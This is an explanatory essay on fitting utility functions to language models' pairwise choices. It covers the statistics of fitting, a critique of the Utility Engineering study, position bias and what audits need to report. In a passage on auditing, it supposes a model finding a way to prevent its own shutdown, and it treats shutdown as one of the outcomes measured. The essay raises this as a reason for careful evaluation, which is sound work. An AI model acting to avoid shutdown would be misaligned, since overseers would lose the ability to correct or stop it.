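# Can a Language Model's Choices Identify a Unique Utility Function?

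## What it means to recover a utility function from choices

A utility function assigns a number to each option in a set, giving higher numbers to the options someone prefers. Economists have long used such functions to describe consumers, and AI researchers have recently begun fitting them to language models. A researcher lists outcomes (a patient recovers, a charity receives a sum of money, a developer shuts the model down) and asks the model which of two it would rather see. After repeating this for many pairs, the researcher computes the numbers that best fit the answers. Some studies that use this method, including *Utility Engineering* (2025), conclude that language models have values of their own.

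How strongly the answers support that conclusion depends partly on whether they fit one utility function or many. To say that only one fits, we have to specify which rescalings count as the same function, which assumptions we are making, and how the model is asked. The protocol is the fixed procedure that produces the choices, which includes the wording of the prompt, the options on offer, the answer format, the sampling settings and the number of repetitions.

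### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

*Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) describes a person's preferences as the answers they would give to a long questionnaire. For every pair of alternatives x and y, the person would choose one of three statements: I prefer x, I prefer y, or I regard the two as equally desirable. To count as a preference relation, the answers must be complete, meaning that every pair has an answer, and transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

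On a finite list of options these conditions guarantee that a utility function exists, and the proof is a recipe for building one. Find the options at the bottom of the list, those that the person ranks above nothing else on it, and give each of them the number 1. Strike them out, find the bottom of what remains, give those options the number 2, and carry on until the list is empty. Transitivity ensures that there is always a bottom to find. Without it the recipe can stall. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no worst option among the three, and no other method of picking numbers would help, since u(A) would have to exceed u(B), u(B) exceed u(C), and u(C) exceed u(A). (On infinite sets the guarantee can fail even for complete and transitive preferences, but the lists that researchers put to language models are finite.)

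The recipe produces one utility function, but others always represent the same preferences. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, the numbers (3, 2, 1) represent this ranking, and so do (100, 2, 1), because the order is the same. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that applying any increasing function to a utility function gives another that represents the same preferences. In the first set of numbers, the difference between A and B equals the difference between B and C, while in the second it is 98 times as large. The answers to the questionnaire give no reason to believe either. Utility is ordinal if only the ranking is meaningful, and cardinal if the relative sizes of the differences are meaningful too. Establishing cardinal utility requires further data or further assumptions. The classic method uses gambles. If the person is indifferent between B for certain and an even chance of A or C, and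 she values gambles by their average utility, then the utility of B must be halfway between the utilities of A and C. The numbers (3, 2, 1) satisfy this condition, but (100, 2, 1) do not.

Real respondents don't always meet the two conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a person who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids of Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. A protocol that accepts only "A" or "B" will still get an answer from her. The data are then complete because of the answer format, and their completeness is not evidence that each answer reflects a comparison.

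Transitivity can at least be tested. Osborne and Rubinstein asked their readers 36 questions, one for every pair from nine holiday packages described by city, hotel quality, food quality and price. By April 2018 they had about 1,300 responses, of which only 15% contained no violation of transitivity. For most of these respondents, therefore, no utility function reproduces every answer. The median respondent was inconsistent on 6 of the 84 possible triples of packages, far fewer than the 44 or so expected from someone who picked among the three possible answers at random. One triple contained the same weekend in Paris twice, with the features in a different order, and a slightly different weekend. Almost everybody rated the two identical packages as equal, yet a quarter of the respondents still violated transitivity on this triple, because their comparison with the third package depended on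 which description of the Paris weekend they were given.

Passing the test doesn't show much either. Many of the consistent responses fitted a simple rule, such as considering only the price. A language model that always picked the option whose description comes first in the alphabet would also make complete and transitive choices. It would therefore have a utility function over patients, charities and shutdowns, but the function would reflect only the alphabetical order of their descriptions.

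### Revealed preference

Early economists took utility to be a quantity of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure it accurately and argued that social scientists should use only rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and defining preference through choice, without reference to mental states. This approach is called revealed preference. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) still describes it as inferring preferences from observed choices instead of taking preferences or utility as given.

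The simplest rule of inference counts x as at least as good as y if the chooser picks x from some menu (the set of options in one question) that also contains y. For these inferences not to conflict, the choices must satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which someone who picks x when y is available may not pick y and reject x from another menu that contains both. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* gives the theorem that choices on a finite set satisfy this axiom exactly when some preference relation represents them, meaning that the chooser acts as if picking the best available option. Choices from two-option menus determine the relation, and the axiom ensures that choices from larger menus agree with it.

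According to Columbia University's *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, the theorem requires choices from at least every menu of two options and every menu of three, and analysts often don't have them. They usually assume instead that the chooser maximises some set of preferences, then work out what the available choices reveal about those preferences. This is reasonable, but they cannot later present the maximising as a finding, because they assumed it from the start.

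A person can violate the axiom without being irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a visitor who stays at a friend's house for tea instead of going home. On the next visit, the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and the visitor goes home. Neither tea nor going home has changed, but the visitor's choice between them has, because the offer of cocaine revealed something about the friend.

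Most economists never fully adopted Samuelson's programme of studying choices without relying on introspection, and he may have changed his own mind about it. The programme is attractive for language models because nobody knows how accurately a model can describe its own motives. But the typical "choice" in this research is itself a verbal answer, in which the model prints a letter and nothing else happens. An analyst can treat that answer as behaviour or as an introspective report, a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws for people. Treating it as behaviour keeps her within Samuelson's programme, but she has so far observed only the printing of letters. If she treats it as a report, she again has to ask whether it is true.

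### How a language model produces a choice

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, as a string of short pieces or tokens, and computes a score for every token that might come next. These output scores, or logits, can be any numbers, positive or negative. A formula with the name of softmax turns them into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

Here s(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens in the model's vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the person running the model can usually set. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

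Suppose the prompt asks for a single letter, and only "A" and "B" have any appreciable probability. The log-odds of A over B are then (s(A) − s(B))/T. If the scores are 2 and 1, the model answers "A" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2, and the percentage approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. The scores and their ranking stay the same throughout. So if one experiment finds 88% and another finds 62%, the difference may reflect only the temperature setting rather than a stronger preference in the first model.

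The random draw is the plainest reason why one question can get different answers. Setting the temperature to zero removes it, although near-ties can still flip from run to run, because parallel hardware does not always add up numbers in the same order. Many current models also write out some reasoning before they answer. The software samples that text too, and the scores for "A" and "B" at the end depend on it. The overall probability of A is then an average over all the reasoning texts r that might have come first:

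P(A) = Σ P(r) × P(A given r)

A run that begins with the patient's interests may almost certainly end in "A", while one that begins with the cost may almost certainly end in "B". Repeated answers can therefore disagree even when the last step is nearly deterministic. Any change to the prompt can also change the scores. s(A) is the score of the letter A in one particular text, so the analyst has to justify any link between that score and the outcome A stands for.

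The raw data are frequencies, so we need a rule for turning them into preferences. The natural rule is that the model prefers A to B if it picks A in more than half the runs. But this rule can produce a cycle even when every answer comes from a consistent ranking. Osborne and Rubinstein illustrate this problem, known as the Condorcet paradox, with three rankings: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. If each run of the model followed one of these, with equal chances, A would beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A, each two-thirds of the time. No utility function would fit those majorities, even though each answer came from a ranking that a utility function can represent.

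### Fit, identification and estimation

Recovering a utility function from choices raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether any utility function fits the choices, whether only one does, and whether a sample of realistic size is enough to estimate it well.

Fit is often the easiest to achieve, and how much it means depends on how many chances the data had to contradict a utility function. With three options, an analyst who compares only A with B and B with C will always find a utility function that fits, because two comparisons cannot form a cycle. Adding a comparison of C with A makes failure possible. Six of the eight possible patterns of answers are rankings and two are cycles, so answers chosen by coin flips would still fit three times out of four. Larger sets of questions are harder to fit by luck. When answers are noisy, a utility function can't be expected to match every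 one, so the analyst instead asks whether it reproduces the frequency of each choice when combined with a model of the noise.

Uniqueness here means identification. A quantity is identified if unlimited data from the protocol, together with the stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. In the example with (3, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1), a complete set of pairwise preferences identifies the ranking but not the gaps. Sometimes the data and assumptions narrow the possible values to a set without picking out one, which econometricians call partial identification. Adding an assumption may shrink the set. If we assume that the log-odds of each choice equal the difference in utilities, the choice frequencies also identify the gaps, though the gaps are then only as credible as that assumption.

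Estimation concerns the data a researcher actually has. Suppose a model's true rate of picking A over B is 55%, and a researcher asks 20 times. There is about a 25% chance that the model picks B more often than A, and a 16% chance of a tie. A list of 100 outcomes has 4,950 pairs, and asking about each pair 20 times would take 99,000 queries. Researchers therefore run fewer queries, and the numbers they publish have sampling error.

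It is useful to keep these questions apart because they have different remedies. More repetitions reduce sampling error, but they can't determine a quantity that the protocol doesn't identify. If the analyst uses only which option the model prefers in each pair, (3, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1) would still fit equally well after a million more answers to the same three questions. Distinguishing between them requires different questions or a further assumption. If no utility function fits the choices, it makes little sense to ask which one is right, even if the best approximation has narrow error bars.

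### What "the model's utility function" may refer to

Even if a researcher states her assumptions, collects a large sample and gets a close fit, it is not obvious what she has found, because people use the phrase "the model's utility function" for claims of very different strength.

In the most modest sense, a recovered utility function summarizes the choices that the model makes under one protocol. Osborne and Rubinstein state explicitly that describing someone by a utility function does not imply that the person consults one, only that the person's preferences could be derived from it. Such an as-if utility function might compress the 4,950 pairwise answers into 100 numbers, and it is useful for predicting the model's answers to the same questionnaire if it is run again.

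Saying that the model has a stable disposition is a stronger claim. It means that the same numbers also predict the model's choices under other protocols, such as with different wording, in another language, from menus of five, or in a task where the model spends a budget instead of printing a letter. Good fit under the original protocol is weak evidence for this, since none of those things varied. In the holiday questionnaire, a quarter of the respondents failed even a very mild version of the test, in which only the order of the features changed.

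An internal objective is a representation inside the model that causes its choices by ranking their outcomes. A model could have stable dispositions without one. For example, a model that had learned case by case what a considerate person tends to say and do might choose consistently across a wide range of settings by relying on many separate habits, with no common ranking behind them.

Philosophers and economists have a similar disagreement about people. Behaviourists hold that preferences are only patterns of choice and do not cause anything. Mentalists reply that preferences are states of mind, while choices are actions. A choice of university course, for example, depends on what the chooser believes it will lead to as well as on what she values, so the choice alone cannot show what she values. Mentalists hold that machines have no states of mind, though one may describe their behaviour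 in terms of preference. Functionalists identify a preference by the part it plays in producing behaviour, whether in a human, an animal or a machine, and count it as real if the best theory of that behaviour needs it. None of these positions corresponds exactly to one sense of "the model's utility function". The functionalist position is the most relevant to language models, because an internal objective must have a causal role but does not have to involve a mind, so a model could have one even if mentalists are right that machines lack states of mind.

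The difference matters in practice to an auditor deciding whether a company can let a model work unsupervised in its accounts. Suppose the fitted utilities rank customers' welfare far above the model's own continued operation. If the utilities only summarize the model's answers to a questionnaire, she knows how it will answer that questionnaire next time. If they reflect a stable disposition, she has some reason to expect similar choices in tasks that resemble the ones researchers have tried. She needs stronger evidence to predict what the model will do in situations unlike any of these, such as one in which it finds a way to prevent its own shutdown. Evidence of an internal objective could help. An alarming ranking may be due to the order in which the prompt listed the options, and a reassuring one may be due to training on how to answer this sort of question, in which case it is very little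 evidence of how the model would handle the accounts.

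## Designing the choice questions and fitting a utility scale

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them, and fitted a utility scale to each model's choices. Several later studies have adopted this procedure. Each step involves a decision that affects what the resulting utilities mean.

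### Writing the questions

Some outcomes are trivial and concern the model itself, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. In others, global poverty falls by 10%, Japan grants citizenship to a selection of AIs, or an asteroid devastates the Earth. The prompt presents two outcomes as observations about the state of the world, followed by the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and an instruction to respond with only "A" or "B".

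This format is called forced choice. Mazeika and colleagues classify the answers as stated preferences rather than revealed ones, so by their own account the data are closer to introspective reports than to observed choices.

The prompt also presents each option as news, and the value of news depends on what one already believes. A model that already believed cancer had been cured might assign a low utility to news of the cure. The prompt doesn't specify the same starting beliefs for every model, so utilities from different models are not perfectly comparable. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this in the version they presented at NeurIPS later in 2025, although they report little distortion in practice.

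The fitted scale can depend on which question the model is asked. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, which applies a version of the method to models from 2026, ranks prominent people using four questions. One is "Who do you care about more?" and another is which of two people the model trusts more to do the right thing. Someone might care more about a friend but trust a judge more, without being inconsistent. The dashboard fits a separate score for each question because pooling the answers would produce a scale that doesn't correspond to any one question.

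### Collecting the answers

Mazeika and colleagues asked the model about each selected pair 20 times at a temperature of 1, ten times in each order. They used the share of the 20 answers that favoured x to estimate how often the model prefers x to y. Twenty answers can only give percentages in steps of five, but they found that asking more often had little effect on the fitted utilities. Mazeika also wrote in an online discussion that repeated runs gave nearly identical exchange rates between goods.

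Temperature appeared to matter even less. For OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, utilities fitted at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99, so the relative positions of the outcomes barely moved. The overall scale may still have changed, because halving the temperature can roughly double every gap between utilities, which leaves the correlation unchanged.

There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, and asking about each one 20 times would take about 2.5 million answers per model. The team used 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total, which still required roughly 179,000 answers. An algorithm chose the pairs as follows:

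1. Begin with a random set in which each outcome appears in two pairs, put those pairs to the model, and fit a first set of utilities.
2. Among the pairs not yet asked, find those with the closest fitted utilities (the lowest 10%) whose outcomes have also had the fewest comparisons (the lowest 20%).
3. Ask about up to 500 of these, fit the utilities again, and return to step 2. With 500 outcomes, the default is 17 rounds.

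Choosing the pairs adaptively saves a good deal of money. Asking about two outcomes of similar value helps to place both, whereas asking whether a model prefers a kayak to an asteroid strike reveals almost nothing. The team reports that the algorithm gives higher accuracy than a random selection of the same number of pairs. But because each round depends on earlier answers, the selected pairs are not a representative sample, so the team tested the fit on separate, randomly drawn pairs.

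In an optional last step, the algorithm uses the fitted utilities to predict choices for pairs the language model was not asked about, adds the most confident predictions to the data, and fits the utilities again. Because these "pseudolabels" are predictions rather than observations, an analyst who uses them has to exclude them from any test of fit, where they would make the utilities appear to fit better than they do.

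*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) avoids the selection problem by using a shorter list of 144 scenarios. It describes a complete set of 10,296 pairs, with ten answers to each, for a total of 102,960 requests.

### From percentages to a scale

The simplest model for turning percentages into utilities is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing x over y equal the difference in their utilities:

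P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y))))

Suppose that A beats B 73% of the time. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1.0, so A's utility is 1.0 higher than B's. If B also beats C 73% of the time, B is 1.0 above C. The gap between A and C must then be 2.0, and putting 2.0 into the formula gives 88%. (Multiplying the odds gives the same result, since 2.7 times 2.7 is about 7.3 to 1.)

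We can check this prediction by asking about A and C directly. If A beats C only 75% of the time, the ranking A, B, C still holds, but no Bradley–Terry scale reproduces all three percentages. Twenty answers about this one pair are too few to distinguish 88% from 75%, because we would expect A to win about 18 times at the first rate and 15 at the second, and chance could easily produce a difference of three. The method gets its power from fitting thousands of pairs at once, adjusting all the utilities together until the predicted choices match the observed ones as closely as possible.

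The units are conventional. The Center for AI Safety's dashboard multiplies Bradley–Terry utilities by 400/ln(10) and adds 1,500, which gives a scale like chess Elo ratings. On that scale, the gap of 1.0 between A and B becomes 174 points, but it still means that the model chooses A over B 73% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model instead. Each outcome has a normal distribution of utilities with a mean μ and a variance σ². Every time the model has to choose, it behaves as if it drew one utility for x and one for y, independently, and picked the larger. The probability of choosing x is then

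P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If all the variances are equal, this hardly differs from Bradley–Terry. With 73% for A over B and for B over C, it predicts 89% for A over C, and researchers would need an enormous number of answers to distinguish 89% from 88%.

Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model that gives each outcome its own variance as well as its own mean utility. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time, and B beats C 73% of the time. Bradley–Terry then predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, but on these three pairs alone, the Thurstonian model can fit any rate between 73% and 100%. If B's variance is very large compared with the others, those win rates require A's mean to be far above B's and B's to be far above C's, so A beats C almost always. If A's variance is large and the other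 two are tiny, the prediction falls almost to 73%. This flexibility is reasonable because some outcomes may really produce more erratic answers than others. But the model has 1,000 adjustable numbers for 500 outcomes, so a good fit to the data used for fitting is weaker evidence than it would be for a stricter model, and testing on other pairs is essential.

### What the fitted models showed

The main text of *Utility Engineering* reports a sample of 18 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones, but the appendix lists 28 open models for "most experiments". The models range from a half-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. To compare models of different capability, the paper plots each result against the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

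Decisiveness was measured first, as the share of a pair's 20 answers that went to the more frequently chosen option, averaged across pairs. A pair that splits 18 to 2 counts as 90% confidence. More capable models were more decisive (the correlation with MMLU was 0.87), and GPT-4o averaged 90.3%. In the same analysis, a simulated model that answered by coin flip scored 58.7% rather than 50%, because 20 coin flips seldom split exactly ten to ten.

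Decisive answers can still form cycles. Mazeika and colleagues sampled triples of outcomes and found that cycles became rarer as models became more capable, falling below 1% for the largest. GPT-4o's rate does not seem to be that low. The conference version of the paper gives the logarithm of its cycle rate as −1.61, which is about 2.5% if the logarithm is base 10, as in their chart. The corresponding figure for the coin-flip model is about 33%. Even at 2.5%, GPT-4o's majority choices come very close to a ranking.

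The test of fit used random pairs of outcomes held out from the fitting. It measured how often the outcome with the higher fitted utility was the one the model picked in most of its answers. This held-out accuracy rose with MMLU score (a correlation of 0.76). It was 92.0% for GPT-4o and 50.3% for the coin-flip model, so the utilities capture a pattern in GPT-4o's answers that extends beyond the pairs used to fit them.

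Held-out accuracy is the right kind of test, but it is limited because it counts only which outcome won. In a Thurstonian model, x wins more than half the time whenever its mean is higher than y's, however small the difference, so accuracy tests the order of the means but not the gaps between them. To test the gaps, researchers would have to compare predicted win rates with observed ones, for instance by checking whether outcomes with a predicted win rate of 70% win about 70% of the time.

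Most random pairs are also easy. Imagine a fitted ranking of 500 outcomes that correctly orders every pair more than 40 places apart and does no better than a coin flip on the rest. About 15% of all pairs are within 40 places, and the ranking would get half of those wrong, so its accuracy would be a little over 92%. GPT-4o's errors need not follow this pattern, but a score of 92% is compatible with utilities that reliably separate poverty reduction from kayaks and do not reliably order neighbouring outcomes. Reporting accuracy separately for close and distant pairs would show how far this is true.

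The team's test of expected utility depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities. They added lotteries to the list of outcomes, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices, as they did for other outcomes. If the model values lotteries by their average utility, this lottery's utility should be halfway between those of $100 and nothing. The mean error was smaller in more capable models (a correlation of −0.87 with MMLU). A similar but weaker trend (−0.68) appeared for events whose probabilities the prompt did not give. For example, the team compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election with the average over individual candidates.

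This is some of the best evidence in the paper that the fitted gaps are meaningful, because the noise in the answers and the treatment of lotteries provide separate ways to estimate the same gaps. The strength of this evidence depends on the choice of lotteries. If two prizes are 0.4 apart on the scale, any lottery that the model places between them is at most 0.4 from their probability-weighted average, or at most 0.2 if the prizes are equally likely. A small error may therefore show only that the model ranks the lottery between its prizes. Dividing each error by the gap between the prizes would remove this problem.

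### The conclusion that Mazeika and colleagues draw

One reason to take the utilities seriously is that the model gave each answer independently, with no record of its earlier answers to make the new one agree with. Even so, one list of numbers predicts most of its choices, and the prediction improves as models become more capable. If the model had merely absorbed unrelated opinions from its training text, there would be no reason for its choice between a kayak and a tax reform to fit with thousands of others. The largest models also come closer to treating lotteries as an expected-utility maximiser would. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

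Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense" and that utility maximisation shapes their outputs. They base this on these results and on signs of the utilities in the models' internal activations. They end the February version of the paper by suggesting "the emergence of genuine internal utilities", but omit the word "genuine" from the conference version.

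The choice data support the first half of this argument well. A model that answered at random, or whose answers were unrelated opinions, would fail every test. But a model that had learned from human writing how good or bad people generally consider each outcome, and printed the letter of the better one, would also be decisive, avoid cycles and achieve high accuracy on new pairs. Its scores would be the same whether its answers reflected its own objectives or its knowledge of other people's. The results establish that a utility function summarises the answers under this protocol, which is less than the paper claims.

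All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and research on later ones has mostly used the method for other purposes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) comes closest to a replication. It uses lists of 136 to 168 outcomes, with a median of about 9,100 questions for each combination of model and subject, and again sets aside pairs for testing. Unlike *Utility Engineering*, it also checks whether saving more members of the same religion, animal species or country gets a higher utility. The average rank correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility was 0.9998 across 21 combinations, and the lowest was 0.9979, so the procedure recovers this obvious ordering almost perfectly on newer models. But passing the check requires little more than comparing two numbers, so it doesn't show how well the method orders outcomes of different kinds.

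*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that deployment context changes how models rank countries, then fits separate Thurstonian scales to 50 outcomes in different contexts. The Center for AI Safety's dashboard covers Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and four other recent models, but its description of the method doesn't mention a held-out test or a cycle rate. The 92% accuracy and the cycle rates above describe older models, so an auditor of a current model should rerun the tests rather than rely on those figures.

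### Averaging over the two orders

Mazeika and colleagues combine the answers from both orders before they fit anything. The reason is that a model may favour whichever option comes first, or the letter "A" itself, and *GYROval* (2026) cites evidence of a preference for "A" across 43 models. In the standard prompt the first option always has the letter "A", so exchanging the options reverses both effects at once. But very different ways of choosing can then produce the same average:

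| How the model chooses between x and y | Picks x when x is first | Picks x when x is second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "A" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Flips a coin on every question | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Values x and y equally and picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Prefers x, with a strong pull towards "A" | 99.8% | 1.8% | 50.8% |

The fitting software uses only the last column. The results for each order identify the model that always answers "A", but they can't distinguish the coin flipper from the indifferent model, because those two have identical figures throughout. To distinguish them, we need other pairs in which one option is clearly better, since the indifferent model will choose consistently there and the coin flipper won't.

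The last row comes from a Bradley–Terry model with an added order effect b. When x is first, the log-odds of choosing it are u(x) − u(y) + b, and when it is second they are u(x) − u(y) − b. In the example, the utility of x is 1.0 higher than that of y, and b is 5. Without the order effect, the language model would choose x 73% of the time. With the order effect and ten answers in each order, all twenty answers would be "A" in about four runs out of five, and the analyst would then record an exact tie.

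Mazeika and colleagues defend averaging in an appendix. They argue that models have learned to answer "A" in both orders to express indifference when the format has no option for it. If so, recording the pair as 50–50 is correct. They give three pieces of evidence. First, order effects become rarer as models become more capable, and in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet they show up in pairs where the model has no clear preference, with GPT-4o tending to answer "A" and Claude "B". Second, across many models, utilities fitted to averaged answers have markedly higher held-out accuracy than utilities fitted without averaging. Third, when offered a car or $3,000, GPT-4o answers "A" in either order, but it consistently picks the money when the sum is $10,000 and the car when it is $1,000.

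The example does rule out the worst possibility, that GPT-4o ignores the options altogether, but it doesn't show that the model is indifferent between the car and $3,000. A constant pull towards "A" would produce the same pattern. The model would answer "A" in both orders when the gap in utility is well below b, and pick the better option in both when the gap is well above b. Order effects would then appear mainly in close pairs, and would be rarer in models with larger gaps or a weaker pull. Averaging would also improve held-out accuracy, because it cancels an effect that the utilities can't explain. We should therefore expect all three pieces of evidence under either account.

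Order effects also occur where indifference is not the natural explanation. *Maya a1* (2026) cites findings that reordering the options in multiple-choice tests changes language models' accuracy by several percentage points, even though those questions have right answers. A defender of the indifference explanation could reply that a model picks a favourite letter when it is unsure of the answer, just as it does when it has no preference. That seems plausible, but it makes picking a favourite letter a general habit for close decisions rather than a learned strategy for expressing indifference, and a model may have a real preference even when the decision is close.

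Further questions could separate the two accounts. Suppose GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders when offered the car or $3,500. If both ties meant indifference, the model would value the car the same as $3,000 and the same as $3,500, so it would value the two sums equally. If it then picked $3,500 over $3,000 in both orders, it must have had a preference in at least one of the apparent ties. Researchers could also add a third answer, "no preference", and see whether models choose it for the pairs on which they previously always answered "A".

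Another approach is to estimate the order effect instead of averaging it away. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting language models that judge pairs of texts, fits a Bradley–Terry model with a separate order effect b for each judge. Showing a pair in both orders makes it possible to separate b from the utilities. This assumes that b is the same for every question, which may be false. The model examined in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) favoured the second option in one study but showed almost no preference for either position in another. Even so, fitting both kinds of model to the answers from each order and comparing their predictions on new pairs would test the indifference account better than comparing averaging with no averaging.

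If the pull is equally strong in both orders, x still wins more than half of the averaged answers whenever the model prefers it, so with enough data averaging preserves the ranking. But the utility gaps estimated from those averages can be much too small. In the table, a preference that should give 73% gives 50.8%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.03 instead of 1.0. In experiments where models chose between two texts, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that order decided about 42% of the items in the runs where this could be checked, and that showing both orders pulled the results towards 50%.

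Mazeika and colleagues maintain that all that matters is whether the preferences reach high accuracy after averaging. This is reasonable for claims about ranking. But high accuracy doesn't show that the gaps between utilities are right, so it can't justify calculations that depend on those gaps, such as exchange rates between lives in different countries.

### What an audit has to report

An auditor who receives a table of fitted utilities can judge it only if she knows how the researchers produced it. At a minimum, they should report:

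- the exact version of the model, the date, the system prompt (the standing instructions given before the question), and whether the model reasoned before answering. The Center for AI Safety's dashboard turns off the models' built-in reasoning but asks for a brief reason before each choice, so its answers come from a different protocol than those in *Utility Engineering*;
- the full wording of the question and of every outcome, including whether choosing one option means that the other doesn't happen, and what the model should assume about the rest of the world;
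- the labels and answer format, with the number of refusals and unreadable answers for each outcome. The dashboard drops these, which could bias a score if a model refuses more often when a particular person is among the options;
- the temperature and the number of answers to each pair in each order;
- the results for each order separately, before any averaging;
- how many pairs the researchers asked about, how they chose them, and whether they added pseudolabels;
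- the statistical model, including whether all outcomes share one variance and how the researchers set the zero and the unit of the scale;
- held-out accuracy on randomly chosen pairs, with the treatment of ties and separate figures for close and distant pairs, along with a comparison of predicted and observed percentages;
- the rate of cycles, how the researchers sampled the triples, and the uncertainty in each fitted utility.

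## What perfect choice data would determine

Suppose we could ask a language model every question in a protocol an unlimited number of times, so that we knew the exact probability of every choice. Anything we still couldn't determine about its utilities would be a problem of identification rather than sampling error.

How much the probabilities determine depends on how we assume utilities produce choices. The table compares the usual assumptions. The last column shows how often, under each assumption, a language model could pick A over C if it picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time.

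| Assumption | What exact probabilities fix | What they leave open | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic choice (only the winner of each pair counts) | The ranking | The size of every gap | More than half the time |
| Bradley–Terry or Luce | Utility gaps, in units of the noise | The zero and the noise scale | 88% |
| Thurstonian, equal variances | Utility gaps, in units of the noise | The zero and the noise scale | 89% |
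| Thurstonian, a separate variance for each option | At best, all means and variances on a common scale | The zero and the scale, and more if the options are few or alike | 73% to 100% |
| Expected utility over lotteries | Ratios of utility gaps | The zero and the unit | Depends on the noise |
| General random utility (any mixture of rankings) | How often an option comes top of each menu | Often, which rankings the model uses | 46% to 100% |

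### From a ranking to a scale

If we use only the winner of each pair, we get only a ranking of the options. To learn about the gaps in utility between them, we also have to use how often each option wins.

Information about the gaps between utilities therefore comes from the model's inconsistency. If a model at temperature zero always picks the patient's recovery over the kayak, and the kayak over the job as a fry cook, its choices reveal the order of the three outcomes but not the gaps between them. Lopsided answers are a problem at higher temperatures too. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, notes that a standard Bradley–Terry or Thurstone fit gives an infinite score to a player who wins every match. Statisticians can add a penalty to keep the score finite, but the score then depends partly on the penalty.

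In the Bradley–Terry model, choice probabilities depend only on differences in utility. Adding 5 to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. The Luce model extends this to larger menus. Each option has a positive weight, and the probability of choosing it is its share of the menu's total weight. Doubling every weight doesn't change these shares. Only the relative weights are identified, as Chambers and Turansick (2025) point out in *The limits of identification in discrete choice*.

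Choices don't determine a zero point for utility. Cattelan observes that two people can give identical answers although one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. Likewise, a utility of −2 for being shut down means that shutdown falls below the point the researcher set as zero, often the average of the list, and not that the language model regards shutdown as bad. Adding an outcome such as "nothing changes" would supply a more useful reference point.

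### Why utility and temperature cannot be separated

If we include the temperature T, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y))/T))

A utility gap of 1.0 at a temperature of 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing the option with higher utility, and so does a gap of 2.0 at a temperature of 2. Doubling all the utilities and the temperature together leaves every probability unchanged, so we can't learn which scale is right by asking about more pairs. The same is true of other noise distributions. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) shows that choices stay the same if we multiply the utilities and the noise by the same positive number. Statisticians usually fix the scale by convention, as *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) does when it sets the noise scale of the Thurstone model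 to 1.

The researcher knows the software's temperature setting, T, but not how strongly the model's utilities affect its output scores. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write each score as κV plus a constant for the prompt, where V is the utility and κ is the factor that turns utility into score. Choices among the options then depend on V only through κV/T. A model with small utility differences and a large κ will therefore choose with the same probabilities as one with large differences and a small κ, if the products are equal. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 doesn't help tell them apart, because it halves the log-odds in both models.

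For models whose weights are public, Buchanan and Foster read the output scores directly instead of estimating them from sampled answers. This removes sampling error, an advantage over most experiments on people, but it still yields κV rather than V. They also assume that κ is the same for every prompt, since otherwise a gap in one question wouldn't be comparable with a gap in another. If a model reasons before answering, the reasoning adds randomness that the temperature of the last step doesn't describe, which makes the effective temperature even harder to estimate.

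Even perfect choice data would not let us compare strength of preference between models. If the utility gap between two outcomes is 3.0 for GPT-4o and 1.5 for a smaller model, GPT-4o may care twice as much, or it may care equally and answer with half the noise. The finding that more capable models are more decisive fits both explanations.

Other comparisons between models don't need a common scale. Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities of more capable models are more similar to one another, as measured by the cosine of the angle between two models' lists of utilities. Doubling one list doesn't change the cosine, but moving the zero does. Adding a large enough constant to both lists would make them look almost identical, whatever they contained. The result therefore depends on a sensible zero, such as each list's average, but doesn't require knowing the temperature.

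### When each outcome has its own variance

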